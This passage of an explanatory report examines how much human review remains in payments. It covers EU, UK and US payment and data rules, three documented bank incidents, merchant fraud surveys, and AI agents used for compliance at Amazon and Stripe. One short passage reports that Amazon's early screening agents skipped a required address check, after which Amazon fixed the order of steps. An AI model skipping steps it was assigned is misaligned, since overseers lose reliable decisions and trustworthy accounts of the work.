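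Payee verification, the first step in the list above, leaves the reviewing to the payer. Under earlier EU law, a bank could rely on the account number without comparing it with the payee's name. The new check applies to ordinary transfers as well as instant ones, and the stated reason is that a payer may be unable to recover money sent to the wrong account. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the payer the account holder's real name. If it does not match, the bank warns that the money may go to someone else, but the payer can still go ahead. A bank that performs the check correctly is not liable for a transfer to the wrong account. If it fails to do so and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer.

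Suppose a fraudster puts their own account number on a builder's invoice. The customer types the builder's name, the banks find that it does not match the name on the account, and the customer sees a warning. A clerk at the customer's bank could not have given that warning, because only the fraudster's bank knew who held the account. The check helps much less if the fraudster persuades the victim to ignore the warning, or to make the payment using the account holder's real name.

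GBIC (2023), the joint committee of Germany's banking associations, objected that matching names would "do little to prevent fraud". Its members had to pay for the service, so they had reason to play down its value, and the objection does not hold for altered invoices. Businesses that send many payments in one file may opt out of name checks, which lets a payroll clerk approve thousands of payments without them.

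Customers can also ask the bank to set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment, and the bank must refuse anything larger. This resembles threshold review, except that nobody reviews the payments above the threshold. Because customers can raise the maximum at any time, a victim who trusts the fraudster can raise it too.

### One day less for US securities

Since May 28, 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required most trades in stocks and corporate bonds to settle one business day after the trade instead of two. It wanted to shorten the period in which one side could fail before delivering, a risk similar to the one Herstatt's trading partners faced in 1974. Firms now have to agree on the details of a trade by that evening instead of the next morning. Employees have fewer hours to fix mismatches, and firms automated more of the matching to prepare. Failed trades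 did not rise noticeably afterwards, so the shorter deadline seems to have done little harm.

### Who pays for card fraud

Liability rules usually don't require a bank to review payments, but they change how much it can lose by not reviewing them. In 1970, after banks had mailed out millions of unrequested credit cards, Congress banned such mailings and capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. An issuer can collect the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the authorized user, such as a space for a signature, but the law doesn't require anyone to look at the signature.

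The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 extended protection to debit cards and other electronic transfers. Congress stated that the Act's main objective was to provide individual consumer rights. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50, and a slower customer up to $500. Customers who don't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can lose everything a thief takes after that deadline. They therefore have to read their statements, as check customers do under section 4-406. But the bank cannot increase their share of the loss by proving they were careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card.

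The Act also requires banks to investigate errors that customers report. A bank normally has ten business days, or 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime, and must explain in writing if it finds no error. In effect, the bank reviews a single payment after it is made, at the customer's request. The law does not require a person to do this review, and for some disputes the bank only has to examine its own records, which software could do.

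Banks began examining more purchases when cheap terminals arrived in the 1980s, not soon after the 1970 cap. In the meantime, issuers could pass some of their losses to merchants through chargebacks.

### Refunds for customers who send the money themselves

US law generally does not protect customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a transfer themselves, but UK rules have done so since October 7, 2024. The customer's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000, and the recipient's bank pays half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to that kind of fraud. Refunds had previously depended on a voluntary code that not all firms had signed. The Payment Systems Regulator wanted the new rules to give both banks a financial reason to prevent fraud.

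Under the cost rule, a bank's share of the loss affects which transfers are worth reviewing. Suppose a review costs £8 and stops 80 percent of the frauds the reviewer sees. A bank that bears none of a £2,000 loss has no financial reason to review the transfer. If it bears half, review is worthwhile once the probability of fraud exceeds 8 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1 percent. If it bore the whole loss, the cut-off would be 0.5 percent. Splitting the loss gives the recipient's bank a reason to watch for accounts that receive stolen money. But it also leads the sender's bank to approve without review some transfers that the two banks together would gain from reviewing.

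Banks refunded about 86 percent of the money lost in covered cases during the first three months, according to the regulator's early figures. These figures do not show whether anyone examined more transfers before they went out.

The EU has agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would tie refunds to screening. Banks would have to monitor instant transfers in real time, and failing to do so would affect whether customers get refunds, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. At that speed, software has to do the monitoring. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported that a committee of the European Parliament approved the agreement on May 5, 2026. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance expected most of the new rules to apply from the first half of 2028.

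### Time to ask the customer

The refund rule gave UK banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers, but they generally had to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. The government decided that this left too little time to investigate some frauds. Since October 30, 2024, banks have been able to hold a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order.

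To delay a payment, a bank must have reasonable grounds by the end of the next business day to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and decide whether to send the money. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay and explain it, and is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

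This rule does more than the other payment rules described here to bring back review before a payment takes effect. It permits human review but doesn't require it, since a bank could send an automated message and wait for a reply. A phone call from an employee may work better with customers who still believe the fraudster's story. We can't judge how well the rule works without knowing how many transfers banks hold and how many of those turn out to be fraudulent, and the regulations don't require banks to publish either number.

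### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which governments may authorize automated decisions.

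An earlier directive contained a similar rule. In 1992 the European Commission explained that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and stop taking responsibility. An employee who intervenes under Article 22 may see the same score and defer to it for the same reason. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of the problem in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score.

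A single declined card purchase probably does not affect a customer enough for Article 22 to apply, but freezing an account might. In that case, the customer has a right to human intervention, but it comes after the decision and the customer has to know to ask for it.

The UK kept this rule when it left the EU, but new Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on February 5, 2026. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the old rule as largely prohibiting such decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new articles turned a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system with safeguards. The government's stated aim, quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*, was a "more permissive framework".

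According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the restriction now covers only significant decisions that rely at least partly on "special category" data, such as information about health or religion. Banks no longer need one of the old exceptions to fully automate other significant decisions, though the people affected can still obtain human intervention afterwards. It is too soon to tell whether banks now do this more often, and the UK regulator began consulting on new guidance only on March 31.

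The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal was still pending on July 1, 2026, when Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement over its content had delayed a vote.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to review every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must normally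 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most fraud scoring falls outside these rules. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that judge a person's creditworthiness but excludes those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (Glacis, *Annex III Classification*). Draft Commission guidelines apply the exclusion when fraud detection is a system's main purpose. They also normally leave systems for detecting money laundering out of the high-risk category (Mondaq, *High-risk AI in financial services*).

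The preamble to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act explains that credit scoring is high-risk because it can determine whether people get housing, electricity or telephone service, and because it may discriminate. Part of this reasoning also applies to fraud detection, since someone whose bank has frozen their account may be unable to pay the rent.

Article 14 does not apply yet, even to credit scoring. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for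 the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Whether an AI agent is high-risk still depends on what it is for, so a coding agent that edits a company's website would normally not qualify.

### Did law lead or follow?

The removal of human reviewers seldom began with a change in law. Banks adopted ERMA, stopped inspecting signatures and introduced fraud scoring mainly because of cost and volume, and the 1990 revision of check law then protected a practice many already followed. Ten-second transfers also began as the banks' own scheme.

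Sanctions screening is the clearest case of law driving the change, because the EU banned a check that banks were performing on every cross-border instant transfer. Employees had already stopped reviewing these transfers because nobody could investigate a flag within ten seconds, so the law removed only the remaining automated check. It will have a larger effect on human review as instant transfers replace ordinary ones, whose flags employees had time to investigate.

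Legal texts are poor evidence of how carefully anyone reviews a payment. Midlantic's tellers ignored even their own bank's written rules, and an employee who provides "human intervention" may spend an hour on a case or a few seconds. Under the Instant Payments Regulation, banks must report every year what share of payments they reject because of asset freezes, but they do not have to report how many payments a person looked at. The Commission must evaluate the new sanctions checks by October 9, 2028.

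## Incident reports: what people caught, what they missed and what was changed

Statutes and bank procedures rarely show what a reviewer did with a particular payment, but courts and reporters sometimes find out after a large mistake. Three incidents are documented well enough to trace from one person to the next: a theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, a loan repayment Citibank made by mistake in 2020, and an $81 trillion credit at Citibank in 2024.

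### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York holds accounts for about 250 customers, mostly foreign central banks. They send it payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network that banks own jointly. In February 2016, hackers used an operator's stolen login at Bangladesh Bank to send their own orders. Reuters reporters Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft from messages, letters and interviews. Many of their sources were anonymous, and the New York Fed declined to answer their questions.

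The New York Fed's system checked that an order had the right format and that SWIFT had authenticated it. Authentication showed that a message came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but not who had typed it. About ten employees handled payment requests, and they mainly looked at orders with formatting problems or a possible breach of sanctions or money laundering rules. Most payments went through without an employee looking at them. The Fed also looked for unusual patterns, but typically not until the day after a request.

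1. On Thursday, February 4, 35 orders totaling $951 million reached New York in about four hours. None named the correspondent bank that should receive the money next, so the Fed rejected them all.
2. The hackers added the missing details and sent 35 orders again. Five of them, worth $101 million, went through automatically.
3. Staff then pulled out several of the others to check for sanctions problems. At the end of the day they sent Bangladesh Bank a question about 12 orders, noting that the payees were individuals. In Dhaka it was nearly 4 a.m. on the first day of the weekend.
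4. On Friday morning a Bangladesh Bank official went to collect the overnight messages. The hackers had disabled the printer. The official assumed an ordinary fault, asked colleagues to fix it and went home.
5. Later on Friday, New York staff reviewed all the orders. They noticed the word "Jupiter", part of a Philippine bank's address, which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. They sent two more messages, one of them about four payments that had already gone out.
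6. Bangladesh Bank managed to print the messages on Saturday. Its staff emailed, telephoned and faxed the New York Fed, using contact details that the Fed monitored only on weekdays. On Monday evening the Fed told them it had alerted the banks along the route.

The first rejection did little to protect the account. Reuters (2016) reported that the Fed blocked the orders because they were missing information, then paid some of them hours later. The hackers learned from the rejection what to correct, and nobody seems to have asked why Bangladesh Bank had sent 35 faulty orders in one morning.

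Luck seems to be only part of the reason the rest of the money stayed put, though one person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders called it a "total fluke". Staff were already uneasy on Thursday because the payees were individuals, and the accounts of the "Jupiter" match place it on Friday. But staff had pulled those orders out to check for sanctions, not fraud, so without the sanctions rules they might not have looked at all. The word "Jupiter" was also not enough by itself to stop a payment, since it appeared in four of the five orders that the Fed paid. Das and Spicer do not explain why those four went through, and a member of Congress told Reuters that she planned to ask the Fed for a clearer explanation.

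Comparing the orders with the account's own history would have been a better test. In the eight months to January, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders, fewer than two per working day, and none had paid an individual.

The thieves got away with $81 million. The fifth payment, $20 million to Sri Lanka, came back because of a spelling error in the order. Reuters' *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (March 2016) said the error helped save nearly all the money the thieves had tried to steal. By July, Das and Spicer credited it only with saving the $20 million. Bangladesh Bank later sued the Philippine bank that had received the $81 million. According to Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024), a New York appeals court dismissed three of the claims and let the case continue.

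Das and Spicer could identify only one specific change at the New York Fed, a 24-hour telephone line for account holders. The hotline addresses the unanswered questions, which were a real weakness, but it doesn't have a person review a payment before it goes out. Spicer and Finkle (2016), in *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*, found that the Fed's security officials had already considered an attack of this kind in earlier years and judged it unlikely.

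### Citibank and Revlon, 2020

In the second incident, people reviewed the payment three times before it left. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to pass on some interest but also sent the lenders the entire outstanding principal, about $894 million, out of its own money and three years early. The evidence is better than for Bangladesh Bank because a judge heard witnesses at trial, and the Second Circuit's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2022) repeats his findings almost word for word.

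Some lenders were exchanging their share of the old loan for a new one that day, and Revlon had decided to pay all the lenders the interest owed so far. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and send the principal to a "wash account", an internal account from which no money leaves the bank.

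Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a rule it called "six-eye" review. A "maker" typed in the instructions and a "checker" verified them. Both worked in India for a contractor, Wipro. An "approver", a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, did the final review.

By default, Flexcube sent money to outside parties. To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three separate fields, but he entered it in only one. The checker and the approver saw this and thought it was correct because they also believed one field was enough. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning gave no amount, and it looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

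Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. But if they all learned the same wrong rule, the second and third will catch almost nothing that the first missed because of it. At Citibank, all three people who approved the payment shared the same mistaken view.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), while others kept more than $500 million. New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed, and in February 2021 the trial judge ruled that these lenders could. Noonan (2021) reported in *Revlon error forces Citigroup to slash profits by $323m* that Citigroup, Citibank's parent, then added $390 million of expenses to its 2020 accounts.

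The appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and that the loan was not yet due. Several signs pointed to a mistake. Shares of the loan were trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value because investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent. Revlon had also not given the three business days' notice required for early repayment. Most of the lenders who kept the money had just authorized a lawsuit accusing Revlon of being insolvent, and their representative filed it about 20 hours after the transfer. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to the case summary in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The $390 million is therefore the loss Citigroup expected in early 2021, and the final loss was probably smaller.

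Citigroup said in 2020 that it had put "significant, additional controls" in place until a new system was ready, ATM Marketplace reported, but it did not say whether these were people or software. After the 2021 ruling, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins, standard loan agreements gained "Revlon blocker" clauses, intended to stop lenders from keeping a payment that a bank sends them by mistake.

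The third change came from regulators. On October 7, 2020, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million and ordered it to overhaul its risk management and data systems. The order, attached to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020), required the redesigned systems to "maximize straight-through processing and minimize manual inputting and adjustments". Straight-through processing means that a payment runs from start to finish without anyone retyping it. According to Banking Dive, the order stemmed in part from the Revlon payment. The payment cannot have been the only cause, because the order came just eight weeks later and describes failures going back several years.

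### The $81 trillion credit, 2024

In March 2024, a Citigroup screen for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments totaling $280 on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. It was a false alarm, and the bank soon cleared the payments. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) describes what happened next, based on an internal account of the incident and people who knew about it.

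The payments stayed stuck in the system even after the bank had cleared them. The bank's technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, approved it for the start of business the next day. The bank then credited the customer's account with $81 trillion, more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets.

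Ninety minutes after the credit appeared, a third employee noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the customer lost nothing. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the bank could not have executed a payment of this size and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

That is plausible for $81 trillion, but less reassuring for smaller errors. If the employee had entered $280,000 instead of $280, the credit would have been too small to distort the bank's balances and too ordinary to trigger most limits. The third employee had an easier task than the first two only because the error was so large.

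Citigroup said the episode underscored its efforts to "continue eliminating manual processes and automating controls." In April 2024, the month of the $81 trillion credit, a copy-and-paste mistake in its wealth division also nearly caused a $6 billion error. Staff found the mistake on the next business day. According to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*, the bank has since introduced a companywide tool to help vet large and unusual payments.

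### Which remedies would have worked

After incidents like these, a bank can add reviewers, improve its screens, set automatic limits, or try to change who bears the loss. The table gives estimates, made with hindsight, of what each measure would have done in the three cases.

| Remedy | Bangladesh Bank | Revlon | $81 trillion credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more reviewer before payment | Probably effective, since staff had doubts once they looked | Probably useless if the reviewer had the same training | Uncertain, since two people had missed it |
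| A better screen | Effective if it compared orders with the account's history | Effective if it compared money going out with money received from Revlon | Effective if it compared the entry with the original $280 |
| An automatic limit | Effective only if set for this account | Effective only if set for this loan | Effective at almost any level |
| Changed liability | Might have led the Fed to screen earlier | Would have made recovery easier | No loss to reassign |

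An extra reviewer would have helped most at the New York Fed, where nobody looked at the five payments before they went out. At Citibank, the reviewers needed more information. Revlon had sent only enough money for the interest, and a screen showing that amount beside the outgoing total would have given even a tired reviewer a reason to stop the payment. Software could also have compared the two amounts and blocked the payment without asking anyone.

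Payment limits take little effort to apply, but they have to fit the customer. The New York Fed handled about $800 billion of payments a day, and the hackers' 35 orders were just over a tenth of 1 percent of that, so a limit on the Fed's total payments would have let them through. A limit on Bangladesh Bank's account might have stopped them, but it could also delay a genuine emergency payment one day.

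The way a limit is set can also let part of a mistake through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Protecht's *Citigroup's fat-finger fail* reports that some controls caught the error, but trades worth $1.4 billion still went through. That was less than 1 percent of the order, but 24 times what the trader had intended.

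The Revlon clauses do not prevent mistaken payments. They may give a bank less reason to catch one, because the bank can expect to get the money back. They are useful mainly between parties who can sue each other and will still be in business afterwards. A contract would not have recovered money from thieves who moved it into Philippine casinos.

The losses also depended on how long the bank could reverse the payment. Citigroup found both of its errors within about a day. It corrected the 2024 error within hours because the money was in one of its own ledger accounts, but in 2020 the money was with other firms and the dispute took more than two years. After-the-fact review can work well for entries that stay inside a bank, but once money has left, the bank usually has to negotiate to get it back.

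### Did incidents bring people back?

These cases give little evidence that a bank will have more people review its payments after an embarrassing failure. The New York Fed's hotline modestly restored human review by making it easier for people to answer a question about a suspicious payment. The extra controls that Citigroup announced in 2020 may have included more reviewers, but the bank described them as temporary, and the lasting instruction from its regulator was to reduce manual work.

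In its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2024, Citigroup also promised to enhance and automate controls, and admitted that some of the work was late. The OCC (2024) had already fined Citibank a further $75 million in July 2024 for missing milestones under the 2020 order. In the following year's *Letter to Shareholders*, Citigroup said more than 80 percent of the overhaul's programs were at or near their target and described using AI to automate manual tasks. It gave no figures for payment errors, so we can't tell whether the automation had reduced them.

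The older failures support the same conclusion. After Herstatt and the Bank of New York's software breakdown, the main remedies were automatic limits and linked settlement rather than more clerks. But there are only a few cases, and two of the three recent ones happened at one bank, which was under orders to automate by the time of the second. Such a bank would probably have blamed manual processing for almost any mistake.

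Automation was also a reasonable response to the two Citigroup errors, which people made while working around software that could not do the job. If the bank's system had released the $280 automatically once staff cleared it, nobody would have had to type anything. But employees get the manual work because it is unusual. Even if a bank automates the next stuck payment, there will be other odd cases, and the staff who handle them will have had less practice.

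The Bangladesh theft is harder to fit into a case for less human review, because software paid five of the fraudulent orders and employees held back most of the others. Still, the obvious lesson for the New York Fed was to look for unusual patterns before paying instead of a day later. People might then examine the flagged orders, but this would be exception review, covering only a few payments.

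### Which failures become known

We know about these incidents because they were large or because somebody leaked them. Banks do not have to report near misses, which are wrong payments that they recover. Gandel and Franklin learned from an internal report that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. Former regulators and risk managers told them that such errors were unusual at US banks. That may well be true, but other banks' internal reports have not leaked, and there is no public data to check it against.

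Successful reviews are even less visible. If a clerk in New York had questioned the first faulty order on February 4 and reached someone in Dhaka by phone, the theft would have failed and might never have made the news. Staff did hold back about $850 million, but the public knows this only because the Fed had already paid out $101 million.

The wording of the reports adds a further bias. Citigroup attributed the $81 trillion error to manual processing and said that its "detective controls" had promptly identified it, but according to Gandel and Franklin, an employee noticed it. Someone who sorted incidents by the banks' own descriptions would conclude that people cause errors and systems find them.

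Citibank's explanation of the Revlon payment has a similar problem. The bank blamed "human error", and three people did misunderstand the software. But the software also sent money out by default, required three entries to prevent that and showed a warning that didn't state the amount. An engineer could fairly have called it a design failure. When a person and a program fail together, the report tends to name the person, who made the last decision and can be questioned by investigators.

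We would need to know how many payments people and machines each handled, as well as how many errors each made, to compare them. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff enter 1 percent of a bank's payments by hand and that these account for half of its large errors. A hand-entered payment would then be 99 times as likely to contain a large error as an automatic one. This would not prove that typing caused the errors, because staff receive the payments that the software failed to process. A fair test would give similar payments to staff and software, and record the errors each caught as well as the errors each made.

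## Surveys and loss figures: how much human review remains in payments

Merchants' own estimates give some idea of how much human review remains in online shopping, which incident reports can't show because they describe only a few payments in detail. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) puts the average share of orders that people screen for fraud at 21 percent. The Council is a membership association for payment and fraud specialists, and two Visa businesses sponsored the survey.

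Online shopping is therefore not fully automated, although the bank's part in it nearly is. The merchant has more time than the bank to review an order, because an employee can examine it an hour later and cancel it while the goods are still in the warehouse.

### What the 21 percent measures

In November and December 2025, 1,278 people who manage payments or fraud for merchants in 37 countries took part in the survey. The fraud specialists among them estimated the percentage of their orders they screened by "human analysis or judgment" and the percentage they screened by software. The average for software was 54 percent. Even if no order went through both, merchants left about a quarter of their orders unscreened and relied on the bank to catch any fraud.

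Each merchant counts equally in these averages, whatever its size. Suppose one merchant has 1,000 orders and reviews 30 percent of them, and another has a million and reviews 2 percent. The average is 16 percent, but people review only about 2 percent of all orders. The true share of online orders that people review could therefore be far below 21 percent.

Labor costs give large merchants a reason to review less. According to Digital Commerce 360, a manual review took five minutes on average in 2012. At that pace, a merchant with 10,000 orders a day would need about 22 full-time reviewers to review 21 percent of them, and a merchant with a million orders a day would need about 2,200.

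The Council's members reported reviewing 8 percent of orders by hand, compared with 22 percent at other large merchants. Members sell more digital goods, which customers expect immediately, so they often have less time for manual review. But only 69 members answered the survey, and the previous year's figure for members was 3 percent, so the exact number isn't very reliable.

### Has manual review declined?

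Visa Acceptance Solutions (2025), the previous edition of the survey, reported an average of 23 percent, down from 25 percent the year before. Part of the latest fall occurred because the 2026 edition included more European merchants, who review fewer orders by hand, and fewer North American ones. Applying the new regional mix to the previous year's regional averages lowers the overall average by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly a third of the fall.

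Older editions of the survey, which the payment company CyberSource produced, make the decline look smaller. MarketingProfs' *Online Fraud Down in 2009* puts the share of orders reviewed by hand at 22 percent for 2008 and 20 percent for 2009. Some later figures cover only merchants that reviewed orders by hand. CyberSource reported that 75 percent of merchants did so in 2011, and that those merchants reviewed 27 percent of their orders. Counting the other merchants as zero gives an average of about 20 percent.

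We can check this conversion against figures for 2010. According to Digital Transactions, 72 percent of merchants reviewed orders by hand that year, and those merchants reviewed 24 percent of their orders. Multiplying the two percentages gives 17 percent, which matches the North American figure in Dark Reading's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag*.

| Year or edition | Average share of orders reviewed by hand | Source |
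|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22% | MarketingProfs |
| 2009 | 20% | MarketingProfs |
| 2010 | 17% | Dark Reading |
| 2011 | About 20% | Calculated from CyberSource |
| 2012 | About 18% | Calculated from Digital Commerce 360 |
| 2024 edition | 25% | Visa Acceptance Solutions |
| 2025 edition | 23% | Visa Acceptance Solutions |
| 2026 edition | 21% | Merchant Risk Council |

The recent editions cover the whole world, but the 2026 average for North America alone was 22 percent, the same as the 2008 figure. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the typical merchant doesn't seem to review a much smaller share of orders than in 2008. Online shopping has grown greatly since then, so people may well be reviewing more orders in total, unless most of the growth went to merchants that review very few.

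Merchants have long wanted to cut manual review. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Global Fraud and Payments Survey Report 2022* (2022) found that most still hoped to depend less on it. In Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024), 32 percent of fraud specialists said that reducing or eliminating manual review was a goal for the coming year. The figure was 35 percent in the next edition and 30 percent in the latest.

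Merchants' spending plans don't suggest that human reviewers will soon disappear. In the survey's 2026 edition, nearly half of senior fraud specialists expected spending on fraud staff to rise over the next two years, while 52 percent expected it to stay flat or fall. The share expecting a rise was 51 percent in 2024 and 49 percent in 2025. These figures cover all fraud staff, including those who manage software, so a merchant could spend more on staff while employing fewer reviewers. Just over half of fraud specialists said they were spending more time on fraud than a year earlier, and only 13 percent said less.

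### People still make many of the refusals

People review 21 percent of orders, and merchants decline 18 percent of those, which is about 3.8 percent of all orders. Merchants reported rejecting 5.2 percent of all orders on suspicion of fraud, so people may be involved in around 70 percent of refusals although they see only a fifth of orders. This estimate is rough, because multiplying two averages doesn't give the exact average for all merchants, and a reviewer may decline an order for reasons other than fraud. But it suggests that many merchants let software approve orders and leave most refusals to people, as the Midwestern card processor did in 1971 with its recorded approvals.

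In 2011 merchants declined 25 percent of reviewed orders. Software may now decline the most obvious frauds itself, or it may send reviewers more orders that turn out to be harmless. We can't tell from the decline rate which is happening, or whether reviewers make good decisions.

CyberSource came closer to measuring the share of frauds that reviewers catch in 2011, when 6 percent of the orders that merchants accepted after review proved fraudulent. For every 1,000 orders reviewed, merchants declined 250 and accepted 750, of which 45 were fraudulent. If all 250 declined orders were fraudulent, reviewers caught 85 percent of the frauds they saw. If only 45 were, they caught half and turned away 205 honest customers. A merchant needs this catch rate to apply the cost rule for review, but seldom learns which declined orders were fraudulent.

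### Disputed charges

Some review happens only after a customer complains. The fastest-growing problem for many merchants is first-party misuse, in which customers dispute purchases they really made. In the 2026 survey, 64 percent of merchants reported an increase. A reviewer would struggle to catch this in advance, because the customer and the card are genuine and the customer may not yet have decided to cheat.

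Merchants estimate that resolving one such dispute costs an average of $82, including staff time, software and fees, up from $74 two years earlier. Most submit evidence such as the delivery address or the customer's login, which staff or software must collect. They win 16.7 percent of all disputes that customers label as fraud. If both averages applied to the same disputes, a merchant would spend about $490 for each one it won. Many of these disputes are probably not worth contesting unless the purchase was large or the merchant wants to discourage repeat offenders.

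### Sanctions matches and AI agents

Compliance departments employ people to investigate possible money laundering and sanctions violations. Nearly all of the European banks' sanctions flags on instant transfers were false, and a commonly quoted figure for false money-laundering alerts is up to 95 percent. Staff therefore spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong, which makes the work attractive to automate.

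Amazon has gone furthest in letting AI agents make these decisions. It checks about two billion transactions a day against sanctions lists, and says that work on this scale requires thousands of human experts. In November 2025 it described a system with three stages:

1. Software compares names and other details with the lists. It matches loosely, so that it catches different spellings, and produces many false alarms.
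2. A conventional machine-learning model discards the weak matches.
3. AI agents investigate the rest. One compares names, for example recognizing that "Ming Li" may be the same person as "李明". Others compare addresses, work out whether the customer is a person or an organization, and examine identity documents. Another agent combines their findings and decides whether the match is real. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to a human investigator.

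Amazon's compliance screening agents decide more than 60 percent of the volume without a person, so people may still handle almost 40 percent. AWS News Feed's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (2025) describes human review as "only for edge cases", and Amazon calls such cases rare, but a share near 40 percent would not be rare.

Amazon reports that the agents have 96 percent accuracy, 96 percent precision (the share of the matches they call real that are real) and 100 percent recall (the share of real matches they find). These numbers are hard to reconcile with ordinary sanctions work, where the European banks estimate that as few as two flags in a thousand are real. In 1,000 cases, 96 percent accuracy means 40 errors, and 100 percent recall means that all 40 are false alarms. At 96 percent precision, 40 false alarms imply 960 real matches, which leaves no cases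 that the agents correctly cleared. Even allowing for rounding, at least about two thirds of the cases would have to be real matches.

Amazon may have tested the agents on an unusual set of cases or calculated the figures differently. Either way, the figures are weak evidence of how the agents perform when nearly every match is false. Amazon also says the agents outperform humans, but it measured the agents against historical decisions. If people made those decisions, agreeing with them can't show that the agents are better.

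In early versions, the agents also treated the address check as unnecessary when two names looked different, and skipped it. In response, Amazon set a fixed order for the steps and prevented the final agent from deciding until all the others had reported. It also keeps a record of every step, so an auditor can see how an agent reached its decision.

### Faster reviews at Stripe

The payment company Stripe uses agents to prepare reviews but leaves the decisions to people. According to ZenML, these reviews are enhanced due diligence, an in-depth check of a customer that may pose a higher risk, so the reviewers are not approving individual payments. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) says that analysts had spent up to 80 percent of their time collecting documents from different systems.

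Stripe divided each review into small questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. For each question, an agent decides what information it needs, requests it from a company database, reads the result and repeats this until it can answer. The reviewer receives the agent's answer as research but must answer every question personally. Agents also receive the reviewers' answers when they work on later questions. So far Stripe has concentrated on questions that agents can research before the review begins.

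The median time to handle a review fell by 26 percent. If this applied to every review, the same staff could complete about 35 percent more of them. Suppose a review used to take 100 minutes, 80 to collect documents and 20 to judge them. The 26 minutes saved could all come from collecting documents, and the reviewer would still spend 20 minutes judging them. Some of the saving could also come from the judging, if reviewers began to accept the agent's answers without much thought.

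Stripe tests the agents against human quality standards before it lets reviewers use them, and reviewers rated the agents' work helpful more than 96 percent of the time. That rating is consistent with both explanations, because a reviewer who copies the agent's answers would probably find them very helpful. Phillippi and Cui don't report how often reviewers change an agent's answer or how often they notice when it is wrong, which would be better evidence.

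Amazon's investigators see fewer cases, while Stripe's reviewers see every case but spend less time on each. Only Amazon's approach would reduce the number of human decisions.

### Fraud losses

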